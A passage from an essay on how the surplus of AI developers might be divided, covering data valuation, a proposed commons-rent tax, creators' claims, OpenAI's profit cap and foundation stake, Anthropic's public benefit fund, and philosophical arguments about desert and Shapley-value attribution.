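| Books and news | 1 trillion | 20% | $1.0 billion | $1,000 |
| Code | 1 trillion | 30% | $1.5 billion | $1,500 |
| Other web text | 8 trillion | 50% | $2.5 billion | $312.50 |

A 100,000-word novel would earn $100 a year from this firm, and a 50-word comment would earn about a cent and a half. The novelist would need 30 years to receive what Anthropic is paying for one pirated book. Even a generous royalty might therefore disappoint most authors.

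The method is practical, but it relies on some debatable choices. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that in scaling laws the value of data depends only on its size, not on what is distinctive about each item. The mixture corrects for differences between broad sources, but not for those between a brilliant book and a dull one. The simple rule also gives the researchers no credit, because scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds data or chips without changing the design. The result also depends on what the fifth is taken from. A fifth of revenue would be $20 billion, which would leave the firm with only $5 billion of surplus.

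These figures also can't show that anyone owes the payment. They measure how much the data helped, and many things help without earning a share, including the published paper on the transformer. Weyl and Castro Fernandez mostly avoid this question by focusing on future content. They think a market for it would serve creators better than payment for past use, and that developers need a steady supply of good data more than they need to save the money.

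RadicalxChange wants creators to bargain collectively, which antitrust law discourages because setting a joint price can look like running a cartel. It therefore proposes binding arbitration if talks fail and an antitrust exemption like the one the Capper-Volstead Act gave American farm cooperatives in 1922. In the calculation above, this would let creators bargain over the whole value of their data instead of a tenth of it. It would also let them withhold something no developer can do without, so the price they obtained might be as far from the value of their contribution as today's price of zero is.

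Paying creators might not protect their other income, either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models creators who choose whether to contribute to an AI product that competes with their own work. A share of the revenue gives them a reason to contribute, and better data makes the product a stronger competitor. Dividing the creators' share by quality instead of equally moves money from the weaker creator to the better one, but doesn't change how much the AI displaces them.

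Much of the money also goes to people other than the original creators. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, expected $138 million from AI licences in 2024, according to Quartz. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) surveys deals from 2020 to 2025 and finds that most left the creators unpaid. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) attributes this to lost records of who made what, weak bargaining power and poor pricing methods. A developer can therefore pay the full market price for an archive while the people whose work is in it receive nothing.

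### Vincent's commons-rent tax

The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent (2026) proposes a tax instead of trying to pay individuals for past use of their data. The tax is based on the presumption that if a firm makes money from a very capable AI system, a good part of that money came from the data commons. By this he means Wikipedia, public code and books, and people's posts and clicks. The firm can reduce the tax by showing that its model's abilities came from data it acquired fairly.

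To do this, the firm would list its data sources and give evidence of how it got each one. It would then show how much it had used each source and run experiments to find out which mattered, for example by training a smaller model without one of them. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and a tax authority would set the rules. The revenue would go to national funds or, ideally, to a global one.

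In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rent, and the law presumes that half came from the commons. If the firm can account for half of the data that mattered, the taxable amount falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. For the example firm, the taxable amount would fall from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion. At a rate of 40 percent, the example firm's tax bill would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Vincent calls the 50 percent a placeholder and wants the presumed share to rise with the system's capability.

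The proposal places the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because only the developer knows what went into its model. A firm that had licensed all of its data would pay almost nothing. Vincent adds that synthetic data should be subject to the obligations that apply to the models and data it came from. Otherwise a firm could escape the tax by having one model write the training text for the next.

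Using capability as a sign of dependence on the commons is harder to defend. Suppose two firms train on the same public text, and one builds a much better model because its researchers are better. Under Vincent's tax, that firm is presumed to have taken more from the commons. It could try to prove otherwise, but data records alone wouldn't help, since both firms used the same data. Vincent concedes that capability can come from many sources and that its link to data might eventually break.

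A developer could also pay less tax by buying Stack Overflow's archive and counting it as licensed data, although the programmers who wrote the answers would get nothing. Vincent wants the reduction only for data from healthy markets in which creators have real bargaining power. Whether that condition solved the problem would depend largely on how strictly the auditors applied it.

### Readers who owe nothing

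A novelist who reads other people's novels before writing her own, whether she buys or borrows them, owes their authors no share of her royalties. In the Bartz case, Alsup similarly likened the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. If people can learn from others' work without owing them a share of what they earn, it isn't obvious why a developer can't train a model on the same terms.

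One reply is that models learn on a different scale. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new legal right to license works for AI training, on the grounds that AI can process vast amounts of information far faster and more cheaply than people can. Chhabria similarly objected to Alsup's comparison because a child who learns to write produces a few competing books in a lifetime, while one person with a model can produce any number.

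Scale by itself doesn't create a debt, since a reader who finishes ten books a week owes no more per book than a slow reader. But scale can undermine the reasons for letting everyone learn from published work for free. That rule suits authors because nearly all of them were once readers, and each produces work that later authors can learn from. A developer that learns from everyone and keeps its weights secret gives back less, though its published research is a contribution.

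Several AI developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. They are entitled to set that condition in a contract, but it is hard to reconcile with developers' argument that whoever learns from a text owes nothing to its source.

This comparison is most persuasive as a defence against a claim to a share of profits. A novelist who stole her thousand books would still owe the bookshop for them, and the settlement concerned that kind of debt.

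### A stream that keeps flowing

One objection to Furendal's talk of enclosure is that copying a web page leaves it in place. He illustrates the objection with a company that builds a hydroelectric plant on a stream. The company owns the electricity, but the water flows on and others can use it to build plants of their own.

He answers that the first developers had an advantage nobody will have again, because they collected the web when it was full of human writing and almost free to take. Since then, AI-written pages have multiplied, websites have begun to charge for access, and models that answer questions have drawn readers away from the sites they were trained on. Brookings (2026) describes publishers losing readers and advertising while language models use their content to answer queries.

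Furendal also expected that extracting the value in the data would never again be so cheap, partly because models trained on other models' output might get progressively worse. That part of his answer now looks weak. Models have kept improving rapidly, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. Newcomers now pay more for data but much less for training.

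His concern about the supply of new writing is more convincing. If programmers stop answering one another on Stack Overflow because they can get answers from a model first, the old answers will still be there, but nobody will write new ones about next year's software. This is a good reason to pay people who produce new material. It doesn't show that a developer owes anything for material it has already used, because a later fall in supply doesn't make the earlier use theft.

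### If practice replaces human text

Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more and more human writing. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the main method is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who design good problems and ways of checking the answers. They call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

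This strengthens the developer's labour-based claim, because more of the model's value comes from people the developer pays. But Goldstein and Salib are writing about monopoly, and they mainly have in mind the data customers type into a chatbot. Their argument therefore counts mostly against claims based on by-products. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on internet text, and Vincent adds that reinforcement learning still relies heavily on data throughout training and testing.

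User data hasn't lost all its value either. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that Meta charges business customers $1.24 more per million tokens (fragments of words) if they don't let it keep their data. For a company that processes a billion tokens a day, the difference is about $454,000 a year. Meta gives the discount for sharing data to the company, though, not to the employees who type it.

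If Goldstein and Salib are right and human data keeps losing importance, a claim for stolen books wouldn't weaken at all, because the wrong lay in taking them. A claim to wages for past work wouldn't weaken much either, since a builder can still ask for her pay if later builders finish the house with better tools.

A claim proportional to contribution would shrink as a percentage, but not necessarily in dollars. If data accounts for 40 percent of a $10 billion surplus, its share is $4 billion. If better training raises the surplus to $25 billion and data's contribution falls to 20 percent, its share is $5 billion. Paine's rule works the same way, because a ground-rent covers only the value the improver didn't add.

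Such a claim would disappear only if a developer needed no human data. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying any human games, so no Go master could claim a share of its earnings. A language model can practise mathematics in much the same way, but it has to learn from people what the words in the problem mean.

Writers may also do better to ask for a fee per use than for a share of the surplus. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and competition cuts their profits to 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each. Ordinary returns to investors could easily use up all of that. Writers who had bargained for a share of the surplus would then get nothing, even though the companies sold $40 trillion worth of AI a year. A fee per use would still be paid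 because it doesn't depend on profits.

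## From 2019: limits and gifts that AI developers have adopted

Few writers have a contract that gives them a share of an AI developer's profits, but two leading developers have made their own arrangements to keep some of those profits from going to investors. OpenAI capped investors' returns in 2019, then removed the cap in 2025 and gave its charitable arm a large shareholding instead. Anthropic set aside shares for a public benefit fund in 2026.

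### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, more than donors were likely to give, so it created a company, under the nonprofit's control, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees would receive profits only up to a limit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. In its announcement, OpenAI described any returns above the limits as "owned by the original OpenAI Nonprofit entity".

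OpenAI defended its hundredfold cap on the first investors' returns as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". An investor who wants 10 percent a year for ten years needs to get back $2.59 per dollar on average. If the venture returns a hundredfold when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, that average requires about a 1 in 39 chance of success. The cap would then leave the first investors an ordinary return and no surplus, but if the chance of success were 1 in 4, they could keep a great deal of surplus.

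A cap of this size also does little to limit investors' returns in a company that raises most of its money late. Suppose the example firm's ordinary return of $15 billion is 10 percent a year on $150 billion of investment. A hundredfold cap would let investors collect $15 trillion in total. If they received $40 billion a year, including both the ordinary return and the surplus, they would reach the cap after 375 years.

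OpenAI loosened the cap before any investor had come close to reaching it. In 2023 The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI then decided to drop them, explaining in December 2024 that investors providing money on the scale it needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees in May 2025 that the old structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). He thought a normal company in which everyone held stock was better now that there were many strong competitors.

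The change took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let the plan go ahead after negotiating conditions.

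EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more at the end of 2025. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, no American charity is larger. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly a dollar for every $4,000 it held. But it had owned the new stake for only two months, and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

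### What the foundation gave up

The table shows who would get what under the two arrangements, using an invented company whose investors put in $10 billion. Under the first, all of that investment has a hundredfold cap, so the investors can receive at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit gets the rest. Under the second, there is no cap, and a foundation owns 26 percent from the start. The amounts are in billions of dollars and assume that the company pays out its whole value.

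| Value of the company | Investors, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Other owners, no cap | Foundation's 26%, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 370 | 130 |
| 1,351 | 1,000 | 351 | 1,000 | 351 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,700 | 1,300 |

At $5 trillion, an investor who put in $10 million gets $1 billion with the cap. Without it, the same investor gets $3.7 billion, if the original investors own everything that the foundation doesn't. The foundation gets $2.7 trillion less than the nonprofit would have had.

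But the foundation does better with the stake than with the cap if the company ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If the company could only end up worth $500 billion or $5 trillion, the cap would be worth more to the foundation on average as long as the chance of $5 trillion was at least 4.6 percent. Anyone who expected AI to create enormous fortunes should therefore have been reluctant to trade the cap for the stake.

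The rising caps complicate this, because ten increases of 20 percent turn a hundredfold cap into a 619-fold cap, which would let investors in the invented company take the whole $5 trillion. So the stake may have been a good trade for the weakened cap, even if it was a poor trade for the original one. The comparison also assumes that the company would have reached the same value either way. OpenAI's leaders believed that investors would not keep funding a company with caps, and if the company had failed as a result, even a large share of it would have been worth nothing.

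### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. On October 18, 2026, eight days before filing to go public, it announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new fund. The plan, described in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), needed stockholder approval. The board could add another 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

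The company suggested the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups directly. Its main example was workers whose lives AI disrupts. It had already committed $200 million to that problem and thought "bolder approaches may be needed".

Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the S-1 filed on October 26. In the S-1, Anthropic reported that it had already contributed 846,840,960 non-voting shares but did not mention a stockholder vote. Token Runner couldn't confirm that one had taken place. A private company's stockholders can often approve a decision by written consent, so they may have approved the contribution without a public meeting.

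The filing also set out the rule for adding shares. The baseline is the public offering price, which Anthropic (2026) gave as $83 when the sale closed. The first milestone is therefore $124.50, the second $186.75 and the third about $280. A milestone counts as reached only if the closing price was above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and the average over the last ten is also above it. Token Runner calculates that three such additions would take the fund to about 11 percent. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), so they would have to rise another 40 percent to reach the first milestone.

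At the offer price, the fund's shares were worth $70.3 billion, about 47 times what Anthropic agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement. No author has any particular claim on those shares. The fund's 5 percent was a share of the company as it stood at the end of June. Anthropic has since sold about 1.4 billion new shares, which reduces the fund's stake to roughly 4.6 percent. The smaller percentage doesn't make the fund poorer, because the buyers paid cash into the company.

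For now, the shares still belong to Anthropic, because the fund that holds them is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Under the S-1, the shares are legally outstanding but are left out of the count for accounting purposes. Nobody outside the company receives anything until the fund sells or donates some of them. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". American law restricts what such a charity may do with its assets. Anthropic has also promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving.

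Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The final prospectus disclosed some of this. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026) reports from it that Anthropic's board will decide on payments until it approves a governance structure for the fund, and that four managers will then take over. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, are co-founders. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board and runs a health charity that works in poorer countries.

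### The other 15 percent

Anthropic says that "roughly 20%" of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for a quarter of that. The rest comes from the seven co-founders, who pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares, and from about half of the staff, whose pledged shares the company matches with new ones. Together these pledges and matches make up about 15 percent of the company, worth about $225 billion at its offer value of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this comes from the founders and how much from the employees.

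日本時事新聞 reports that the final prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary, revocable and without legal force, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients to each founder. A founder could therefore fulfil the pledge by giving everything to a museum in twenty years' time.

Anthropic recorded costs of $541 million for the matching programme in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, around 6 percent of its operating expenses in that period. It issued 30.6 million shares for matches early in 2026 and another 28 million after the end of September. Other shareholders bear part of this cost because each new share slightly reduces their fraction of the company.

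These pledges are more closely connected to labour than Anthropic's fund is. The founders and many of the employees helped build the models and received shares as part of their pay. If anyone has a labour-based claim to the surplus, they do, and they are giving up some of it. The fund also takes from investors who did none of the work, though people who bought shares in the public offering could read about the fund first and pay less because of it.

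### Compared with the windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, a firm's payments depend on its profit as a share of gross world product. The other arrangements work differently.

| Arrangement | What triggers a transfer | Who can change it | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap | An investor reaches the agreed multiple | The nonprofit, by agreement with investors | The nonprofit's board |
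| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Nothing for the 26 percent; the share price for more | The foundation and the company, under state supervision | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic's fund | Nothing for the first 5 percent; the share price for more | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board, then four managers |
| Windfall clause | Profit above 0.1 percent of gross world product | The firm and whoever can enforce the promise | A fund or trust agreed in advance |

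The example firm owes nothing under the windfall clause. If it put 5 percent of its shares in a fund like Anthropic's, the fund would own $1.25 billion of each year's surplus. The holder of a stake like the OpenAI Foundation's would own $6.5 billion of it. Shares therefore capture much more than the clause does of the moderately large profits that a real developer might earn soon.

The clause requires a firm earning $2.4 trillion a year to pay $250.8 billion. If Anthropic earned that much and investors valued it at ten times its yearly profit, it would be worth $24 trillion, which is 16 times its value at the offer price and enough to pass six milestones. If the board had added the full 2 percent at each milestone, the fund would own about 17 percent of the company, and its share of the year's profit would be $408 billion. That share would be $120 billion if the board had added nothing. The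 board's choices could therefore change the fund's share by $288 billion a year, which is more than the total due under the clause.

How the board used that discretion would depend on who controlled the board. Zinner explains that the founders' special share decides the vote for three of the seven directors and that the trust elects the other four, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders have little say, which may help the fund, since they might prefer to keep the extra 2 percent. The people the fund is meant to help have no vote. OpenAI has separately proposed a government-held stake, which would at least involve elected officials.

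OpenAI's cap shows the risk of relying on early promises. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to sign a windfall clause while a windfall still looked unlikely. OpenAI made its promise at such a time, and its investors had agreed to it by contract, but it didn't last. The nonprofit had the right to returns above the cap and could give that right up, and at the time of the change nearly the same people sat on its board and the company's. A windfall clause would need recipients who were more independent of the firm and less eager for it to raise money.

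### Whose money it was

The cap and the fund rest on different assumptions about who owns the surplus. Under the cap, investors paid for a limited claim, as a lender pays for a right to interest, and never acquired a right to more than their multiple. The arrangement required no generosity from them or the nonprofit. Nozick would accept it because everyone agreed to the terms. It also fits Hobhouse's rule that people should receive what it takes to get their best work and the community should have the rest, except that here the rest goes to a private charity.

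In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI applied the same limit to its staff. It predicted that it would create far more value than "we'd owe to people who invest in or work at" the company. On this view, the researchers' labour gave them a claim to an agreed reward, even a huge one, but not to any value above that.

If the excess belonged to the nonprofit, removing the cap gave investors something that had not been theirs. That wasn't necessarily unfair, because the nonprofit received 26 percent of the company in exchange. But the change was then a sale of a charity's property, and whether the price was fair depends on the odds of enormous success. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and others had objected to an earlier version of the plan in an open letter in April 2025, partly because it would let investors keep profits that were supposed to benefit humanity.

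Anthropic's fund starts from the opposite assumption, that the whole company belongs to its shareholders. Its board issues new shares for a good purpose, which leaves every other shareholder with a smaller fraction. The company presents this as something its leaders are forgoing. It says that technology firms commonly give executives more and more stock as the company grows, and "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit." This would be a real sacrifice if the board would otherwise have made such awards. Presenting it this way also takes for granted that executives who raise a company's value should naturally be rewarded for it, which is close to the desert claim that Mankiw defends and Knight rejects.

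Giving money away doesn't prove that the giver had a strong moral claim to it. Someone who finds a wallet may willingly hand it over, and an heir may give away an inheritance in the same form whether they think it undeserved or fully earned. A pledge differs from a debt when circumstances change, because a founder who revokes a pledge has disappointed people but one who refuses to repay a debt has wronged the creditor. Anthropic has kept the rights of an owner by keeping its pledges revocable and its milestones discretionary.

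The companies don't cite a debt as a reason for sharing either. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that the companies call sharing imperative because AI could disrupt people's work and livelihoods. That is an argument from need and from the harm AI may do. It supports paying a dismissed translator whether or not her translations were in the training data, and it gives no special claim to a novelist whose books were in the data but whose income is safe.

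### Public relations and taxes

Some observers suspect other motives. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, treats the pledge as part of a defensive effort by the leading labs amid growing public hostility to AI. The announcement also came just before a record share sale, when good publicity was unusually valuable.

Publicity can't explain all of it. The founders made their pledges when Anthropic was a new company with no product, and the matching programme had cost about $2.6 billion by the end of September 2026, before the share sale. Mixed motives are common in philanthropy, and a worker who receives money from the fund has little reason to care about them. Motives matter more for predicting what the company will do when giving becomes expensive. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a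 technology policy institute at Cornell University, makes this point about Anthropic's public mission in general. She expects the "real test" to come if serving the public conflicts with making a profit. Other experts in the article say the company has wide leeway to judge whether it is benefiting society.

Voluntary giving may also put off taxes, as Larks argued about the windfall clause. In the example firm, 5 percent of the shares carries a claim to $2 billion of the $40 billion profit. Ignoring existing taxes, raising the tax on profits by five percentage points would bring in the same amount. Unlike a tax, the fund could easily pay people in other countries, but Anthropic has not committed to spending any of it abroad.

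## 2025 and 2026: measuring what a developer contributes

A firm can give away shares without knowing how much of their value it earned. In two recent papers, philosophers try to work out how much of an income someone can claim as their own. Evan Behrle argues in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* that even a very large contribution gives a worker little claim to a very large income. Thomas Mulligan, who thinks justice consists in giving people what they deserve, concludes that AI companies deserve only part of their income.

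### Behrle's magic house

Behrle begins with a 2020 presidential debate in which Michael Bloomberg said he should have earned his fortune. Bernie Sanders replied that Bloomberg's workers might have played some role in it. Behrle uses this exchange to argue against the view, familiar from Clark and Mankiw, that pay should match contribution. Unlike Rawls, he doesn't rely on the fact that nobody chooses their talents. He grants that some people contribute far more than others, but asks whether they can take the credit for what they contribute.

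Behrle calls this view the contribution principle. He measures contribution by marginal revenue product, the market value of the output a firm would lose if a worker left and wasn't replaced. He thinks this is the best measure available to his opponents, because an economy exists, roughly, to benefit the people in it, so a person's contribution is the difference she makes to others. The measure is crude, since it gives more weight to customers with more money and ignores any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. Behrle sets these flaws aside because he thinks his argument works against any measure of the difference one person makes.

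He then imagines a hundred people building a house of mud and thatch. Each brings a little material, and they could have built the house without any one person's share. The house is magic and multiplies whatever they put inside by a hundred. Ninety-nine of the builders can each grow one bushel of wheat, and the last can grow ten. They carry in 109 bushels and come out with 10,900.

The group would have 1,000 fewer bushels without the best grower and 100 fewer without any one of the others, so by marginal product she deserves ten times as much as each of them. Behrle thinks this can't be right, because 990 of her 1,000 bushels depend on a house that all of them built. Their building work isn't counted in anyone's marginal product, since no single builder made a difference to the house.

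Marginal product mismeasures contribution when people depend on a crowd in which no individual matters much. Behrle's *You Didn't Earn That* gives the example of lithium miners. Without lithium there would be no batteries, no phones, and nothing for a product manager at Apple to manage. But the mine pays its miners individually, and it could easily do without any one of them. Depending on others isn't enough to cause this problem. Behrle borrows an example in which a green fertiliser makes a plant grow two inches, a blue one four, and both together fourteen. Leaving out the green reduces growth by ten inches, and leaving out the blue reduces it by twelve. Their marginal products are nearly equal, although the blue is twice as good on its own, because each depends so heavily on the other.

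The people who wrote the public web are in much the same position as the builders, since a developer needs their writing as a whole but could do without any one person's.

### How much of a contribution is one's own

Behrle next uses the aboutness principle, which Mulligan himself defends. It holds that a person can deserve something on the basis of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about that person. The review of Mulligan's book *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of an essay, which can make the person who wrote it deserving, but not someone who copied it from a friend.

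Suppose a researcher adds $5 million a year to the example firm's output. That $5 million would not exist without her work, but it also wouldn't exist if everyone who runs the power companies, makes chips or keeps the payment system running stopped working. If there are ten such groups, each makes the same $5 million difference as she does, and the eleven differences add up to $55 million. Behrle sees no problem with this for praise, because giving one person full praise takes none away from anyone else. But money is limited, so when eleven parties have the same kind of claim to the same $5 million, none of them can deserve all of it.

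The researcher could answer that the others also depend on her. If she loses credit because they make her work valuable, she should gain credit for making theirs valuable. Behrle replies that one worker's effect on everyone else's productivity is usually tiny. By textbook reasoning it may even be negative, because an extra worker leaves the others with slightly less equipment each. Road workers together make a country more productive, but hardly anyone would notice if one of them were absent. Most of an economy's output therefore comes from cooperation for which no individual can claim much credit, and Behrle thinks nobody could cite their own contribution as a reason against sharing that part equally.

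This step is less convincing for AI research than for road work. The textbook reasoning assumes that people share a limited stock of machines, but Romer pointed out that an idea doesn't run out when more people use it. Someone who finds a better way to train models could raise the productivity of millions of people. Behrle accepts for the sake of argument that a few entrepreneurs may have effects of this size, but replies that those effects also depend on many groups of workers. That is true and may be enough to deny the inventor full credit, but it doesn't show that her share should be close to everybody else's.

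The argument also gives writers no special claim. Power workers and lithium miners are as essential to the example firm as the people who wrote its training data, so the writers would have to share the pool with them. Behrle holds that the dead have no claim to today's output, which excludes the writers of most old books.

### The reply from defenders of desert

Mulligan and the British political theorist David Miller both defend the contribution principle. According to Behrle, they require roughly Rawlsian fair equality of opportunity but think an unchosen talent can make someone deserving. Their view suggests a good reply, which an anonymous reviewer also put to Behrle. The house multiplies everyone's wheat by a hundred, so it can't explain why one person has more than another. The best grower has more because of a fact about her, which is that she brought ten times as much wheat.

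Behrle answers that the builders made the house as well as using it. The best grower's 1,000 bushels would all be lost without her, and 990 of them would be lost without the house, so the builders as a group should get about half the credit for her contribution. The same goes for everyone else's contribution. If half of the 10,900 bushels goes into a pool that all hundred share equally, the best grower gets 554.5 bushels and each of the others gets 104.5. She gets about five times as much as each of them instead of ten times.

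In this example, the answer only halves the inequality. To reduce it much further, Behrle has to rely on a real economy having more essential groups. If ten groups each deserved as much credit as the grower, she would keep about 91 of her 1,000 bushels and receive another 99 from the pool. Each of the others would have about 108 in total, so she would have less than twice as much as each of them.

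The reviewer's reply works well when comparing two AI developers with the same web pages and papers, but not when comparing a developer with the people who wrote the pages. An illustrator whose pictures helped train a model, for example, has no data centre in which to multiply her own work.

In another reply, Mulligan suggests dividing whatever is left over in proportion to each person's effect on everyone else's productivity, even if all the effects are small. Behrle objects that this gives tiny differences far too much weight. If 99 builders each accounted for 0.001 percent of the house's effect and one accounted for 0.1 percent, that one builder would receive about half of everything.

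A more general doubt is whether anyone can deserve a particular sum. *Desert* (Hurka 2014) discusses an objection by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that what people deserve depends only on facts about them, while the justice of one person's share depends partly on facts about other people. Behrle responds by treating economic desert as comparative. On this view, the best grower may deserve some multiple of what the others get, but not a fixed number of bushels regardless of how they fare. An AI developer's claim to deserve $25 billion is therefore incomplete until it includes what the chipmakers, writers and power workers deserve.

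### What AI companies deserve

Mulligan thinks people who contribute more should have more, but he argues that AI companies don't deserve all of their income, because they didn't contribute the public data on which they trained their models, or all of the algorithms. He makes this argument in "What Do AI Companies Deserve?", a new article in the journal *AI and Ethics* that he told colleagues about in August 2026. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan 2026) gives the article's abstract. He applies the argument to the leading laboratories and to ordinary firms that use AI in production. After formally dividing up the contributions to a model, he finds that the companies deserve a "plausibly small" amount.

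Mulligan had already reached a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. His 2018 article "Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?" (listed on PhilPeople) examines six types of rent and concludes that people do not deserve them and that confiscating them would not be unjust. The example firm's $25 billion is rent by definition, so on this view the firm deserves none of it, however good its researchers are. The newer argument may persuade people who think that skill can make a rent deserved, because it allows the developer a share and concerns how large that share is.

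### Dividing the $25 billion

Mulligan separates the contributions using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. As in the plan to pay copyright owners, each participant's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. The shares add up to the total, and participants who contribute in the same way get the same amount. The invented cases below apply this rule to the example firm's surplus and are not Mulligan's own.

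Suppose the surplus requires the developer, the public data and the published methods, and any two are worth nothing without the third. The three can arrive in six orders, and whichever arrives last gets credit for the whole $25 billion because it completes the set. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third, or about $8.3 billion.

If a rival could have built the same model, there are four participants, and they can arrive in 24 orders. The example firm gets credit only if it arrives after both the data and the methods but before its rival, which happens in two of those orders. Its share falls to a twelfth, or about $2.1 billion.

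In the final case, there is no rival, and the data is split into two bodies, such as books and code. The model needs both. There are again four participants, but now all are essential, so each gets a quarter. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Example firm | Rival | All data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three essential participants | 8.3 | none | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| A rival could replace the firm | 2.1 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
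| Two essential bodies of data | 6.25 | none | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The example firm's staff did the same work in all three cases. A rival that is a perfect substitute costs the firm $6.25 billion, of which two-thirds goes to the data and the methods and a third to the rival. With ten interchangeable developers, each would get about $38 million. Marginal product gives developers even less credit. Once there are two, removing either one loses nothing, so each has a marginal product of zero.

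Desert may not depend so heavily on whether someone else could have done the work. If a swimmer saves a drowning child while another swimmer is about to jump in, she deserves as much gratitude as if she had been alone on the beach. A developer can likewise deserve full credit for a model that a rival would also have built. But that credit is praise, and the developer's claim to the money is weaker if the public would have had the same model anyway.

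The result also depends on how many participants are counted, and no fact about the model determines that number. If the data were divided into ten essential bodies, the firm's share would fall to a twelfth, the same share it gets when a rival could replace it. The firm could respond by counting its researchers, founders and chips separately. If the data and the methods counted as one participant each, there would be five essential participants, and the firm's side would get three-fifths of the surplus, or $15 billion. Counting only those who could separately refuse to take part would include a large publisher and exclude a person who once posted a recipe, but the rule would then measure bargaining power more than contribution.

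Treating all the data as one essential participant also ignores that writers can replace one another. Suppose there are very many writers and the model needs only half of them, no matter which half. The writers get the credit only if the developer and the methods both arrive before half of the writers do. Each has an even chance of arriving that early, so the chance that both do is one in four. The writers would therefore share $6.25 billion, and the developer would get about $9.4 billion. If any tenth of the writers were enough, the writers would share only $250 million.

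This is still better for writers than marginal product, which would give each of them nothing, so the Shapley value partly answers Behrle's complaint about crowds. But he rejects it for a whole economy, because calculating the share of an analyst at an investment bank would mean asking what she would add if she were the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. An economy that small would have no investment banks, and her kind of work wouldn't exist.

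The same problem arises, less severely, for AI. The first case assumes that the developer would be worth nothing without public text, but it might have used its engineers and chips to make other products. If those products would have earned a surplus of $10 billion, the developer would get that $10 billion plus a third of the remaining $15 billion, for a total of $15 billion. The data and the methods would get $5 billion each. A claim about the firm's contribution is therefore partly a guess about what its staff would have done without the internet.

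Developers could also exploit this kind of measurement. Several royalty schemes would pay authors according to how strongly their works influence a model's output. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and Smith, 2026) shows that a company can shift the measured influence towards copyright-free data of its choosing while still benefiting from the authors' works. The company can do this without altering those works or breaking the scheme's rules.

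The table illustrates in simplified form why this would pay. If the developer adds free text that could fully replace a licensed archive, the archive's share falls from $8.3 billion to $2.1 billion, as the developer's own share did when a rival appeared. Another $2.1 billion is attributed to the free text, and nobody collects it.

### How soon someone else would have done it

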